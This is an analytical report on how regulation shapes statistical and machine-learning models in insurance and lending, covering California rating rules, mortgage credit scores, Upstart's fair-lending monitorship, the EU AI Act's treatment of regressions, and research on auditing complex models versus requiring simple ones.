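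In July 2006 the state closed the gap by requiring every optional factor to weigh less than driving experience. Insurers had 30 days to file new plans and two years to phase them in (Insurance Journal, 2006). Their associations asked the courts to stop the rules and lost in August. One association told Insurance Journal (2006) that, to its knowledge, all its members would file their plans the next morning. A judge dismissed the lawsuit in February 2007, ruling that the regulations "simply track the language" of the initiative (Insurance Journal, 2007). The judge also saw substantial evidence that prices based on ZIP codes were arbitrary and did not reflect costs, according to Consumer Reports' *Court ends insurers’ lawsuit on CA auto regs*.

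Under the current rule, location can still affect premiums more than driving record does, because the regulation treats the frequency and severity of claims in an area as separate factors. In the example above, each could weigh almost $48, so together they could move premiums by up to about $96.

Nobody has isolated what the ranking cost or saved. *What Works* (2013), a Consumer Federation of America report by Hunter, Feltner and Heller, credits Proposition 103 with saving motorists over $100 billion. *Rethinking Prop 103's Approach to Insurance Regulation* (2023), from the International Center for Law & Economics, disputes a similar claim of $154 billion. Both estimates cover the whole law, which also ordered refunds and made insurers get approval for their rates. The ranking mainly moves costs from some drivers to others, which a figure for total premiums would not show.

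### Pricing wildfires from past losses

California's regulations under Proposition 103 also required home insurers to base their charge for wildfires on a long-run average of past losses. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 homes and has had one major fire in 20 years, which cost it $200 million. The average is $10 million a year, or $100 per home. The year before the fire, the same method would have produced a charge of zero.

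A catastrophe model instead simulates thousands of possible fire seasons and estimates the damage to the insured homes in each. A simplified model might estimate a 2% chance each year of a fire that costs the insurer $400 million and a 0.5% chance of one that costs $2 billion. The expected annual loss is $18 million ($8 million plus $10 million), or $180 per home, even if neither fire has ever happened. The estimate can also fall when owners or towns reduce the danger, for example by clearing brush. *Department of Insurance expanding coverage for Californians who need it most* (California Department of Insurance, 2025) says that the old method ignored billions of dollars of such work and made rates jump after major fires.

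Insurers had no equivalent of the averaging gap here. Proposition 103 did not require them to offer cover, so if the permitted rate was below their own estimate of the risk, they could sell at a loss or stop selling. Allstate paused new home policies in 2022, and State Farm stopped taking applications in May 2023.

Homeowners who could not find an insurer turned to the FAIR Plan, California's insurer of last resort. It had about 450,000 home policies in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2020. *Luxury Homes Are Raising Risks for California FAIR Plan* (Woody, 2026) lists Beverly Hills, Malibu and Bel Air among the wealthy places that now add to the plan's risks.

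### The reform of 2024

In December 2024 California let insurers use catastrophe models for wildfire if they agreed to cover more homes in risky areas. Ricardo Lara, the insurance commissioner, also let them include in their rates the cost of reinsurance, the cover that insurers buy against their own large losses. Lara's department created the post of model adviser to check the models (California Department of Insurance, *In a California “first,” Commissioner Lara announces enforcement of regulation*). Once the department has reviewed a model, any insurer can use it in a rate filing.

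The first review took six months. Insurance Journal's *California Department of Insurance Completes Final Review of Wildfire Model* (2025) reported in July that the department had finished reviewing the model from Verisk, a data company. By 1 August, the department had also cleared models from Karen Clark and Company and Moody's. Mercury, Allstate and CSAA were the first insurers to say they would use the models.

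According to *Insurers say they're starting to write new California homeowner policies* (Sumagaysay, 2026), an insurer that uses a model must meet one of three targets. The first is to raise its market share in high-risk areas to 85% of its statewide share, so an insurer with 10% of the state's market would need 8.5% of the market in those areas. The second is to increase its policies in those areas by 5%, and the third is to grow by 5% by taking customers from the FAIR Plan.

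The early results are disputed. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group whose founder wrote Proposition 103, searched rate filings and found that insurers had promised only 12,189 new policies since January 2025. Over the same period, they had requested or obtained $571 million in rate increases under the new rules. Only five of the ten companies had promised to sell more policies, and some of the others said they already met the 85% target. The department called these figures "incomplete and premature" but had not published its own.

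The group's figures work out to about $47,000 in higher premiums for each promised policy. This may make the reform look worse than it is, because existing customers pay the increases and insurers would have obtained some of them under the old rules. A fair test would compare the rate each insurer obtained with the rate it would have obtained based on its past losses.

### Consumer groups' objections to the models

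Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a catastrophe model's estimates are right. Private companies own the models, and critics such as Consumer Watchdog have called them black boxes. Opponents also argue that the models could raise prices, but that alone is a weaker objection, since a model that corrects an underestimate has to raise some prices.

The state has only partly addressed this objection. Outside groups can petition to join a review. The California Department of Insurance's *Insurance Model Advisor and Pre-Application Required Information Determination Procedure* lists a local fire-safety group among those admitted to the review of a model from the data company Cotality. But the procedure also includes a non-disclosure agreement, so participants may be unable to publish what they find.

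Even with full access, outsiders would have too little data, as supervisors do when they check banks' safest loans. The chance of seeing no destructive fire in 20 years is 82% if the annual risk is 1% and still 67% if it is 2%, even though the higher risk would double the premium. The old rule had the same problem because it relied on this kind of record.

Consumer Watchdog has a financial interest in these proceedings too. Proposition 103 lets groups claim fees for representing consumers, and Consumer Watchdog requested compensation for its part in making the catastrophe-model rule.

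### How much the old rule contributed

The ban on models was one of several causes of the insurers' retreat. When State Farm stopped taking applications, it blamed construction costs that had outpaced inflation, growing exposure to catastrophes and the price of reinsurance. Higher construction costs make every claim more expensive, however insurers calculate the wildfire charge. Insurers also left parts of Florida and Louisiana after hurricanes, even though those states allowed catastrophe models.

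Slow approvals are a separate problem, because permission to use a model does not shorten the review. If costs rise by 8% a year and approval of a new rate takes an extra year, the insurer's rate will be about 8% behind its costs, even if it estimated wildfire losses perfectly. Critics of Proposition 103, including the International Center for Law & Economics, blame California's review process for making prices slow to respond.

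The period since the reform is also hard to interpret, because the Los Angeles wildfires began days after the department opened its model review on 2 January 2025. The FAIR Plan then had to collect $1 billion from the state's insurers to help pay its claims. *FAIR Plan rate hike adds to California homeowners' insurance strain* (Rosanes, 2026) reported a 29.1% increase in the plan's rates.

Insurers have begun to return. Toth (2026), in *After 3 Years of Retreat, Insurance Capacity Is Returning to California*, finds the clearest evidence in the market of last resort. Toth runs a company that sells property-risk models to insurers, so he stands to gain if the reform succeeds, but the department and Consumer Watchdog agree that companies have promised new policies. The old rule probably discouraged insurers from covering risky areas, because it could set the wildfire charge far below their own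 estimates. Nobody can yet measure how much, because the state began allowing models and reinsurance costs at the same time.

### The required mortgage score

The third rule required a specific product, a credit score model known as Classic FICO. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge lenders upfront fees that depend partly on the borrower's credit score. By 2022, they had required Classic FICO for nearly 20 years, according to their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA, 2022), which now operates as US Federal Housing. A lender could use any other model for its own decisions, but it needed a Classic FICO score, where one was available, to sell the loan to either company.

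The regulator has been trying to replace the score since 2014:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | FHFA and the two companies begin to consider newer scores |
| 2018 | Congress requires a formal process for approving score models, and FHFA stops its own review to set one up |
| October 2022 | FHFA approves two models, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, and plans to require both on every loan |
| January 2025 | FHFA abandons its target of late 2025 and sets no new date |
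| July 2025 | FHFA decides to let lenders choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 for the time being |
| September 2026 | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac open VantageScore 4.0 to all their lenders |
| September 2028 | FHFA's target for opening FICO 10T to all lenders |

FHFA judged both new models more accurate than Classic FICO. They can count rent and utility payments when credit files include them, and they use trended data, which shows how a borrower's balances have changed over time. FHFA did not quantify the improvement in its 2022 announcement, so the loss in accuracy from keeping Classic FICO is unclear.

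### Why replacement took so long

Part of the delay was procedural. FHFA issued its approval rule in 2019, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac invited applications in 2020, and testing lasted until 2022. After that, the main obstacle was that many other systems relied on the old score. Lenders' software, the two companies' fees, and the standards for mortgage insurers all had to change.

Lenders and investors also wanted to know what the new scores meant before using them. If 700 on one scale carries the same risk as 720 on another, a fee table built for the first scale will misprice loans scored on the second. Checking this requires the new scores of past borrowers and a record of who repaid. FHFA published such data for VantageScore in July 2024 but could not do so for FICO 10T until July 2026. National Mortgage Professional's *Inclusive Credit Scoring Nears Reality After FICO, FHFA Strike Agreement*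 (2025) described FICO's December 2025 agreement to release the data as the end of a major obstacle.

The first target date had been early 2024. HousingWire's *2025 Housing Market Forecast* attributes the postponement to concerns from the industry and members of Congress. FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026) reports nearly a thousand responses to a survey on the transition and attributes the indefinite delay of January 2025 to industry feedback.

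Waiting didn't hurt FICO at first, because lenders had to keep buying Classic FICO until a replacement was ready. But because of the missing data, VantageScore 4.0 now has a two-year lead over FICO 10T.

### Lobbying and prices

The three national credit bureaus, Experian, Equifax and TransUnion, created VantageScore and sell the credit reports used to calculate both its scores and FICO's. In 2018 FHFA proposed to exclude any score developer that shared ownership with a credit bureau, which would have kept VantageScore out. VantageScore objected, and FHFA's final rule, *Validation and Approval of Credit Score Models* (2019), omits the exclusion. Dropping it probably affected competition more than any later argument about accuracy.

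FICO says its newer model, 10T, improves risk management, and that lenders can test this on the historical data. FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, has attacked the company's prices. *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026) quotes his claim that the price of a score has risen by 1,800% since 2020. If the current price is $10, the 2020 price would have been about 53 cents.

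In October FICO said it would keep charging lenders in its Preferred Program $10 for a bundle of Classic FICO and 10T. Equifax had promised to charge $1 for VantageScore 4.0 through 2027 (Nunes, 2026, *Equifax holds $1 VantageScore 4.0 price through 2027*). Competition has produced a much cheaper score, though the bureaus can afford a low price because they also earn money from credit reports.

Credit reports account for more of the total cost than scores do. Brokers said in January that a credit check using all three bureaus cost over $200. Even if a lender pays FICO $10 per score, the three scores cost $30. *US regulator says credit scoring firm FICO increasing prices for borrowers* (Jackson, Acharya and Gillison) reports that mortgage lenders have asked FHFA to require less from the bureaus for borrowers with good scores, and that Pulte said the agency was studying the use of a single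 report. The bureaus' trade association, whose members would lose sales if FHFA required fewer reports, says that three are "critical to the safety and soundness" of the industry.

### Choosing the higher score

VantageScore 4.0 began with a limited rollout. MBA Newslink's *FHFA, HUD Announce Next Steps for VantageScore 4.0, FICO 10T Adoption* reported 21 lenders in April 2026, and Bolivar describes a pilot with 50 lenders by the time it ended. Pulte's order of 4 September extended the rollout to every lender that sells loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac (Once, 2026, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*). That month, 37% of conventional applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting software included a VantageScore.

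Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at first required lenders to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before calculating the fee. Since 1 October they have applied the same fee table to FICO and VantageScore without the subtraction. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708, which would have been 688 after the subtraction. Rocket Mortgage said that customers who saved money with VantageScore saved an average of $1,600 at closing.

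People with long credit histories may score lower on the new model, according to a loan originator quoted in *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026). But a lender that has both scores can use whichever produces the lower fee. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would then charge too little for the risk they take, even if both models are accurate. Suppose each score differs from the borrower's true position by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20 points. The higher of the two will be too high by 20/√π, or about 11 points, on average.

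The 2022 plan to require both scores on every loan would have made this harder. Under the current rules, lenders must use the same model for all the borrowers on a loan but can choose a different model for the next loan. FHFA has promised to develop safeguards "as appropriate".

Some lenders remain cautious about VantageScore. *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules* (Once, 2026) reports an industry veteran's warning that the score is far from becoming standard. The argument over FICO's prices also continued into December, when a lenders' group asked the company for more time and FICO replied that the request rested on misunderstandings (Sexton, 2026, *Credit score cost battle intensifies as lenders ask FICO for more time*).

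The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages for many first-time buyers, will accept both new models from 1 January 2027. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac expect their first FICO 10T loans in a pilot that December. FHFA intends to retire Classic FICO but has not set a date.

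## Moving complex models out of reach and lobbying over the rules

Firms have also responded to the rules without simplifying their models. A bank can use a complex model for a task the rules don't cover, rely on another company's model, argue that its model falls outside a legal definition, or ask for a different rule. These responses are lawful if the firm is open about what the model does, but hiding or mislabeling a model's use to escape a duty that applies to the firm is evasion.

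### Neural networks for card fraud

Card issuers adopted neural networks about 25 years before Equifax marketed one to lenders. In September 1992, HNC Software introduced Falcon, which estimated the probability of fraud each time someone tried to pay by card. It compared the purchase with the cardholder's usual spending and recent patterns of fraud. By the late 1990s, 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers used it, according to American Banker's *Card Briefs*. Lenders meanwhile kept using scorecards to assess applicants.

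Regulation B's definition of adverse action excludes most refusals to authorise a purchase at the point of sale, so an issuer that blocked a suspicious payment did not have to give the customer a statement of reasons. It did have to give one if it rejected an application because it suspected a false identity. American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud*, from the early 1990s, mentions trading, mortgage appraisal and debit card fraud as other uses for neural networks, none of which involves deciding whether an applicant deserves credit.

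This pattern suggests that regulation kept neural networks out of lending, but fraud detection also suited them better. A card can produce hundreds of transactions a year, and their order and timing matter, whereas a scorecard used about a dozen summaries of a credit file. According to Machine Learning Times, a group of banks also pooled their data to train Falcon. Fraud checks had to be made while the customer waited, which left no time for a clerk to study each cardholder's history. Horan (2014), in *Evolution of Fraud Analytics*, recalls that counterfeiters were defeating the physical security features on cards, and that Falcon checked transactions in real time.

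Fraud teams also get faster feedback. Cardholders usually notice a false charge within weeks, while a lender may wait two years to learn whether a borrower repays. In Hand's data on British loans, much of a complex model's advantage would have faded before the bank knew the outcomes. A fraud team can retrain its model many times in that period. Card issuers would therefore probably have adopted neural networks before lenders did, even if lenders had never had to explain a refusal.

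Explanation was also technically possible. FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* describes a tool that supplied reasons with Falcon's scores to help analysts decide which transactions to investigate. FICO, which bought HNC about ten years after Falcon's launch, now has an interest in presenting itself as a pioneer of explainable AI. A rough reason can also help an analyst without being accurate enough for a legal notice. The duty to give reasons held lenders to a higher standard, but data and speed probably explain more of the early difference. Regulation likely became more important once boosting offered lenders a clear gain in accuracy.

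The EU's AI Act exempts fraud detection from its rules for high-risk systems, so a lender might be tempted to describe a credit model as a fraud detector. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 interpret the exemption narrowly, requiring fraud detection to be the system's main intended purpose, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). A lender that uses a neural network to catch stolen cards is adapting lawfully, but it would be evading the rules if it called a repayment model a fraud model.

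### Choosing whom to invite

Lenders can also use complex models in marketing, where they have few duties to explain them. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender can obtain a prescreened list of people who meet its credit criteria if it makes each of them a firm offer of credit. People who don't make the list have not applied for anything, so they receive no notice of refusal.

Suppose a bank uses a boosted model to choose which one million of five million people will receive an offer, and 20,000 of those who receive it respond. The bank then checks the respondents with a scorecard and gives reasons to anyone it refuses. The four million people left out by the boosted model will not learn why. They can still apply, but they may never hear of the offer.

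The legal duty to give reasons begins with an application, so the gap comes from the law's design rather than from evasion by the bank. Regulation B does prohibit lenders from discouraging applications on grounds such as race, but the CFPB narrowed that prohibition in April 2026.

### Upstart and its partner banks

Banks can also lend using a model that another company built. Upstart runs a lending platform whose machine-learning model estimates the chance that a borrower will default or repay early. Banks that use the platform can keep the loans they make, and institutional investors buy some of the others. According to the CFPB, banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion through the platform in 2021.

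Under this arrangement, the bank is still the lender and must still give reasons. Regulation B's definition of a creditor includes anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions, so it can also cover a platform. Federal guidance on model risk applies directly to the bank but only indirectly to its supplier. The arrangement would become evasion if the bank used the supplier's trade secrets to excuse inaccurate notices.

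Upstart sought legal protection openly. In September 2017 the CFPB issued it the first of two no-action letters, in which the agency promises not to take specified enforcement action against a company. The first letter lasted three years and required Upstart to report lending and compliance data, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter To Upstart Network*.

In 2019 the CFPB published results from Upstart's own comparison. Its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, and average interest rates on approved loans were 16% lower. The traditional model used neither machine learning nor Upstart's unconventional data, such as education, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from model form.

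The CFPB issued Upstart a second no-action letter in November 2020. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022) explains that, while the letter was in force, the CFPB would not act against Upstart for discrimination, for discouraging applicants on prohibited grounds, or for unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. That list does not include the duty to give reasons for a refusal. Upstart had to notify the CFPB before making significant changes to its model.

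That condition ended the arrangement. In April 2022 Upstart told the CFPB that it intended to add a large number of new variables. The CFPB wanted time to evaluate them, and Upstart asked to give up the letter instead. The termination order, quoted by Banking Dive, describes the changes as "time-sensitive". Upstart could then update its model without the CFPB's review, but it lost its protection from enforcement. The company was again subject to the ordinary law, so this was not evasion. The case does suggest that the burden of prior review for each change can outweigh the value of legal certainty to a firm, even one that asked for the arrangement.

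The CFPB had said a month earlier that its no-action policy "proved to be ineffective". The bureau adopted a new version in January 2025 and withdrew it that May.

### The dispute over less discriminatory models

Upstart had also agreed to outside scrutiny. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, accused it of charging people more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the findings, but that December it signed an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) describes the outcome of the monitoring.

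Before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their average admission-test scores and used graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial minority group, so that their average matched that of other colleges. Suppose graduates earn an average of $40,000 at these minority-serving colleges and $50,000 elsewhere. If one minority-serving college had an average of $44,000, 10% above its group, the model would treat its graduates as earning $55,000, 10% above the average elsewhere.

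The monitor found no evidence that any individual variable acted as a close substitute for race, national origin or sex. But it could not rule out that the model combined harmless-looking variables into such a substitute, because the monitor's method did not test the interactions between variables that machine learning creates. A scorecard that counts each variable's effect separately would not have posed this problem.

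The monitor found lower approval rates for Black applicants. It measured the gap with the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by a comparison group's. If a lender approves 36% of Black applicants and 42% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.86. The monitor searched for a less discriminatory model when the gap was statistically significant and the ratio was below 0.90. Such a gap is not illegal in itself and, in the monitor's experience, not unusual. But under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lender may have to adopt an alternative that reduces the gap and still serves its legitimate business needs.

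Relman Colfax found an alternative model that it considered likely to be viable, but Upstart disagreed about how much less accurate an alternative could reasonably be. Suppose the existing model scores 0.800 for accuracy, with an uncertainty range of 0.790 to 0.810, and the alternative scores 0.795. Relman Colfax would accept the alternative because its score falls within that range. Upstart would compare the two models directly on the same cases, as Koklev did, which measures the difference between them more precisely than either score. If the difference is 0.005, give or take 0.002, Upstart would conclude that the alternative is worse.

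Upstart's method is better for detecting a difference, but it does not show whether the difference matters. With sixteen times as many test cases, it could detect a loss of little more than 0.0005, which could rule out almost any alternative. The monitor warned that less discriminatory models might then "rarely if ever be adopted", because developers have already tuned the existing model to score well on the chosen measure.

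The monitor's test has a similar weakness. With nine times as many cases, its range would shrink to roughly 0.797 to 0.803, and the alternative that had passed would fail. Neither test measures how much the loss matters commercially. Some lenders avoid this problem by deciding in advance how large a drop in performance they will accept, for instance the same drop they would accept in an ageing model before rebuilding it.

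Upstart replied that, unlike a traditional bank, it depends on lenders and investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy. The monitor found that the alternative model predicted default almost exactly as well as the existing one, although Upstart also needs to predict early repayment. The monitor accepted that a court might side with Upstart.

Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations. The monitor wanted Upstart to use a newer technique for reducing disparities when the ratio fell below 0.90, but the company, citing operating costs, planned to use it mainly below 0.80. The CFPB has since removed the effects test from Regulation B, which weakens federal legal pressure on lenders to adopt such alternatives.

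### Whether a regression counts as AI

European firms have tried to keep their simpler models outside the AI Act altogether. The Act lists two high-risk uses in finance, as the European Parliament noted in a resolution: assessing consumers' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. The duties apply only if the model is part of an "AI system", which the Act defines as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers" how to produce outputs from its inputs. The position in 2026 was roughly as follows:

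| Use of the model | High-risk under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees that score consumers for loans | Yes |
| Stand-alone logistic regression for the same purpose | Disputed |
| GLM that prices life or health insurance | Disputed |
| Any model that prices car insurance | No |
| Model that calculates capital for consumer loans | No, unless the bank also uses it to score applicants |
| Model for detecting card fraud | No, if that is its main purpose |

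Banks lobbied to exclude logistic regression from the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, according to MLex's *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act*. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* that the Commission's departments disagreed about this, which delayed the guidelines on the definition. The Commission published the guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them in July.

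Paragraph 42 of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) seems to give the banks what they wanted. It excludes systems that improve or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The stated reason is that these systems do not go beyond "basic data processing", and long-established use is given as one sign of this. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) observed that such an exclusion could take many credit-scoring systems out of the Act.

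The wording is less clear than it first appears. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), argues that paragraph 42 covers regression only when it helps to solve optimisation problems. Other parts of the guidelines support this reading. They describe supervised learning as learning from examples with known outcomes, which is what a developer does when fitting a logistic regression to past defaults. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

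The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (April 2026), written on behalf of about 2,500 banks and insurers, expressed concern that the EU's AI Office might be reconsidering the exclusion. The industry wanted stand-alone regressions and GLMs to stay excluded, but accepted that a regression could be part of an AI system if other components shaped its decisions. Revolut's experiment, in which a pretrained transformer supplied the inputs to a logistic regression, would probably count as AI under this test. The industry's proposal is therefore harder to exploit than a rule based only on the final model.

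Supervisors have made similar requests. The European Central Bank (2026) asked lawmakers to exclude GLMs used for credit scoring from the high-risk category because they are transparent and already closely supervised. It also pointed out that banks are supposed to use their capital models in lending decisions. One supervisor might therefore review a bank's capital model while another reviewed a closely related credit score, and the two could give conflicting instructions.

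EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, argued in an April letter that insurers' GLMs are not autonomous, according to MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU's AI Act* (2026). The Actuarial Association of Europe (2026) supported the letter. In July, EIOPA followed up with its *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026). A GAM, or generalized additive model, replaces the straight-line effects of a GLM with curves.

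The argument about autonomy is weak under the Commission's guidelines, which treat a system as having some independence if it produces an output that no person specified exactly. The German Association of Actuaries' *DAV Calls for Legal Clarification* (2026) adds that GLMs do not change themselves after deployment. But the Commission does not require a system to adapt in this way to count as AI, and many boosted models do not change after deployment either. Transparency is a better reason to treat GLMs differently, but the present definition does not obviously make that distinction, so it is a reason to amend the law.

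The German actuaries also warn that a broad definition could encourage complexity. Suppose a boosted model would earn a bank €300,000 a year more than a regression, and complying with the Act would cost €500,000 a year. If the Act covers both models, the bank pays the €500,000 either way and chooses boosting. If the Act exempts the regression, the bank is €200,000 a year better off keeping it. An exemption for simple models can thus restrict model form in practice without a ban.

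In *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), the European actuaries' association asks the Commission to classify systems by autonomy and human oversight, not statistical complexity. It also asks for an exemption for a list of named techniques, which is slightly inconsistent with the first request. A list is easier to apply, but it would give firms a reason to describe new models as old ones.

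### Later dates and different duties

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Luxembourg's bankers' association, the ABBL, asked for a delay until August 2028 and an explicit exclusion for regression. Lawmakers delayed the duties until 2 December 2027, and *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that the industry approved.

A bank's duties will depend on whether it builds the model. IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) explains that a firm that develops or substantially changes a scoring system is its provider, responsible for risk management, data quality, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. A bank that only uses the system has lighter duties, such as monitoring and human oversight. A bank can therefore lawfully reduce its work by buying a score, but the supplier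 still has the heavier duties. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

A firm would not necessarily avoid these duties by using a general chatbot. DLA Piper notes that a firm that directs such a system to a high-risk use may become its provider. Under the draft guidelines, a supplier that markets a system for almost any purpose cannot avoid the high-risk category with a brief disclaimer in its terms of service.

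### Evidence of influence in the United States

American trade associations welcomed two recent changes to federal guidance, but their statements are limited evidence that the associations caused the changes. When regulators replaced the model risk guidance in April 2026, American Bankers Association president Rob Nichols thanked them and said the association had "consistently urged" an update. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026) also quotes him approving of the exclusion of generative and agentic AI. His statements show that the association lobbied for an update and liked the result, but they don't identify any change that the agencies made because of its arguments.

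The evidence of lobbying is weaker still for the CFPB's withdrawal of guidance in May 2025. In *CFPB withdraws interpretive rules, advisory opinions, policy statements, more*, America's Credit Unions supported the bureau's move towards formal rules, which give the industry a chance to comment. Its list of the withdrawn documents most relevant to its members included overdraft policies and no-action letters, but not the circulars on explaining refusals. The statement is no evidence that the trade body lobbied against those circulars.

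The evidence is stronger for the mortgage score, because FHFA itself cited industry feedback when it postponed the replacement. The US Chamber of Commerce formally requested a later start for Colorado's rules on automated decisions, but had not obtained it by late November.

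## When limiting model form beats auditing complex models

A regulator that distrusts lenders' complex models can require simple ones, or allow complex ones and audit them. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, worked out mathematically when each policy serves the regulator better. They conclude that auditing usually works better if it examines the right part of the model. Cynthia Rudin, whose team entered an interpretable model in FICO's 2018 contest, argues that interpretable models should be the default for high-stakes decisions. Much of the dispute is about how accurate a simple model can be.

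### The two policies

In the mathematical model, a lender wants to predict repayment as accurately as possible. The regulator has a somewhat different aim, such as a smaller gap between racial groups or fewer defaults in a recession. The lender's model is too complex for the regulator to inspect in full, but the regulator can inspect a simple explanation of it. This explanation is a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few chosen variables, which shows how the predictions change, on average, with each variable.

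Under a simple-model policy, the lender may use only a linear formula with a few variables. The regulator can read the whole formula and set its weights, but loses any information the other variables would have added. Under an audit policy, the lender may use any model, as long as the explanation of it shows the weights the regulator has set. The lender adjusts the part of the model that the explanation covers and keeps its preferred predictions for the rest.

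Let L be the lender's ideal prediction for an applicant and R the regulator's. Auditing is better for the regulator if

min(e) average of (L − R − e)² < min(s) average of (R − s)²

Here e is any correction the regulator can make through the variables in the explanation, and s is any permitted simple model. The left side measures the disagreement the audit cannot correct, and the right side measures how far the best simple model falls short of the regulator's ideal.

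In an invented example, half of all applicants have paid late, and half of each group have a credit line secured on their home. The lender's data come from good years, when people with such credit lines defaulted slightly less than others. The regulator worries about a recession, when they would default more. The estimated default risks are:

| Applicant | Regulator's ideal | Simple model, late payments only | Complex model, audit of late payments | Complex model, audit of credit lines |
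|---|---|---|---|---|
| No late payment, no credit line | 7% | 10% | 12% | 7% |
| No late payment, credit line | 13% | 10% | 8% | 13% |
| Late payment, no credit line | 27% | 30% | 32% | 27% |
| Late payment, credit line | 33% | 30% | 28% | 33% |

An audit of late payments changes nothing, because both sides agree that a late payment adds 20 points. Every estimate is still 5 points from the regulator's ideal, so the average squared error is 25. The simple model is off by 3 points, a squared error of 9, so using it is better than auditing late payments. But an audit of credit lines removes the error completely.

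The size of the disagreement matters too. If the lender's data showed that a credit line added 2 points of risk and the regulator wanted 6, even the audit of late payments would leave the estimates off by only 2 points and beat the simple model. Limiting form is therefore the better policy when the disagreement is large and hard to capture with a few variables, and the regulator's own ideal is close to a simple model. In a 2024 revision, Blattner and colleagues similarly argue for allowing complexity only if the misalignment is limited and complex models perform sufficiently better.

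Limiting model form can also create a conflict between the regulator and the lender. Suppose they agree on how to predict each person's risk, but the regulator cares mainly about rural borrowers and the lender about its customers as a whole. A flexible model can fit both rural and urban borrowers, so the regulator has nothing to correct. With a simple model, the lender has to trade accuracy for one group against accuracy for the other, and it would choose the balance that suits its typical customer.

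### The lending test

Blattner and colleagues tested the policies on the credit files of about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012, using over 200,000 for training. The lender's boosted model used 518 variables to predict default within two years. The simple model was a linear regression with five variables, and each explanation also used five. A general tool explained the boosted model with the variables that best predicted repayment, while a targeted tool used those that best predicted whether the applicant belonged to an ethnic or racial minority. The researchers had estimated minority status from names and addresses. The simulated lender approved anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repayment.

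| Model | Approval gap between non-minority and minority applicants | Gap in average predicted repayment | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, unregulated | 4.5 points | 10.1 points | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general tool | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted tool | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, lender's choice of weights | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice of weights | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

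Predicting the average repayment rate for everyone would give a squared error of about 0.130. According to the paper's introduction, the simple model narrowed the approval gap by only 1.0 point, but the detailed results show the gap falling to 1.0 point. The simple model therefore achieved most of what the regulator wanted, but it was much less accurate.

The targeted tool worked by changing how the model treated variables such as the average credit card limit. In the unregulated model's explanation, a limit one standard deviation higher reduced predicted default by about 4 points. In the regulator's version, the same increase raised predicted default by about 0.8 points. The general tool left this variable out because it focused on past credit problems.

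The approval gap disappeared partly because of the 85% cut-off. The gap in average predictions was still 4.0 points with the targeted tool, slightly more than with the regulator's simple model. The audited model was better for the regulator overall because it was much more accurate.

In a second test, the regulator cared only about accuracy in a recession. The researchers assumed that 50,000 people whom lenders had recently rejected would all default in a recession and repay otherwise. The squared error in the recession was 0.178 for the unregulated complex model, 0.175 for the regulator's simple model and about 0.156 with either explanation tool. The choice of tool hardly mattered because the variables that signal ordinary default also signal default in a recession.

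### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, since a perfect explanation would be the model itself. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90% of people, a person who receives it cannot tell whether she is among the other 10%.

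An explanation can also reproduce a model's predictions but misdescribe how the model makes them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial model that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have relied on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Rudin would call such approximations "summaries of predictions", and the term also fits the explanations in the lending test.

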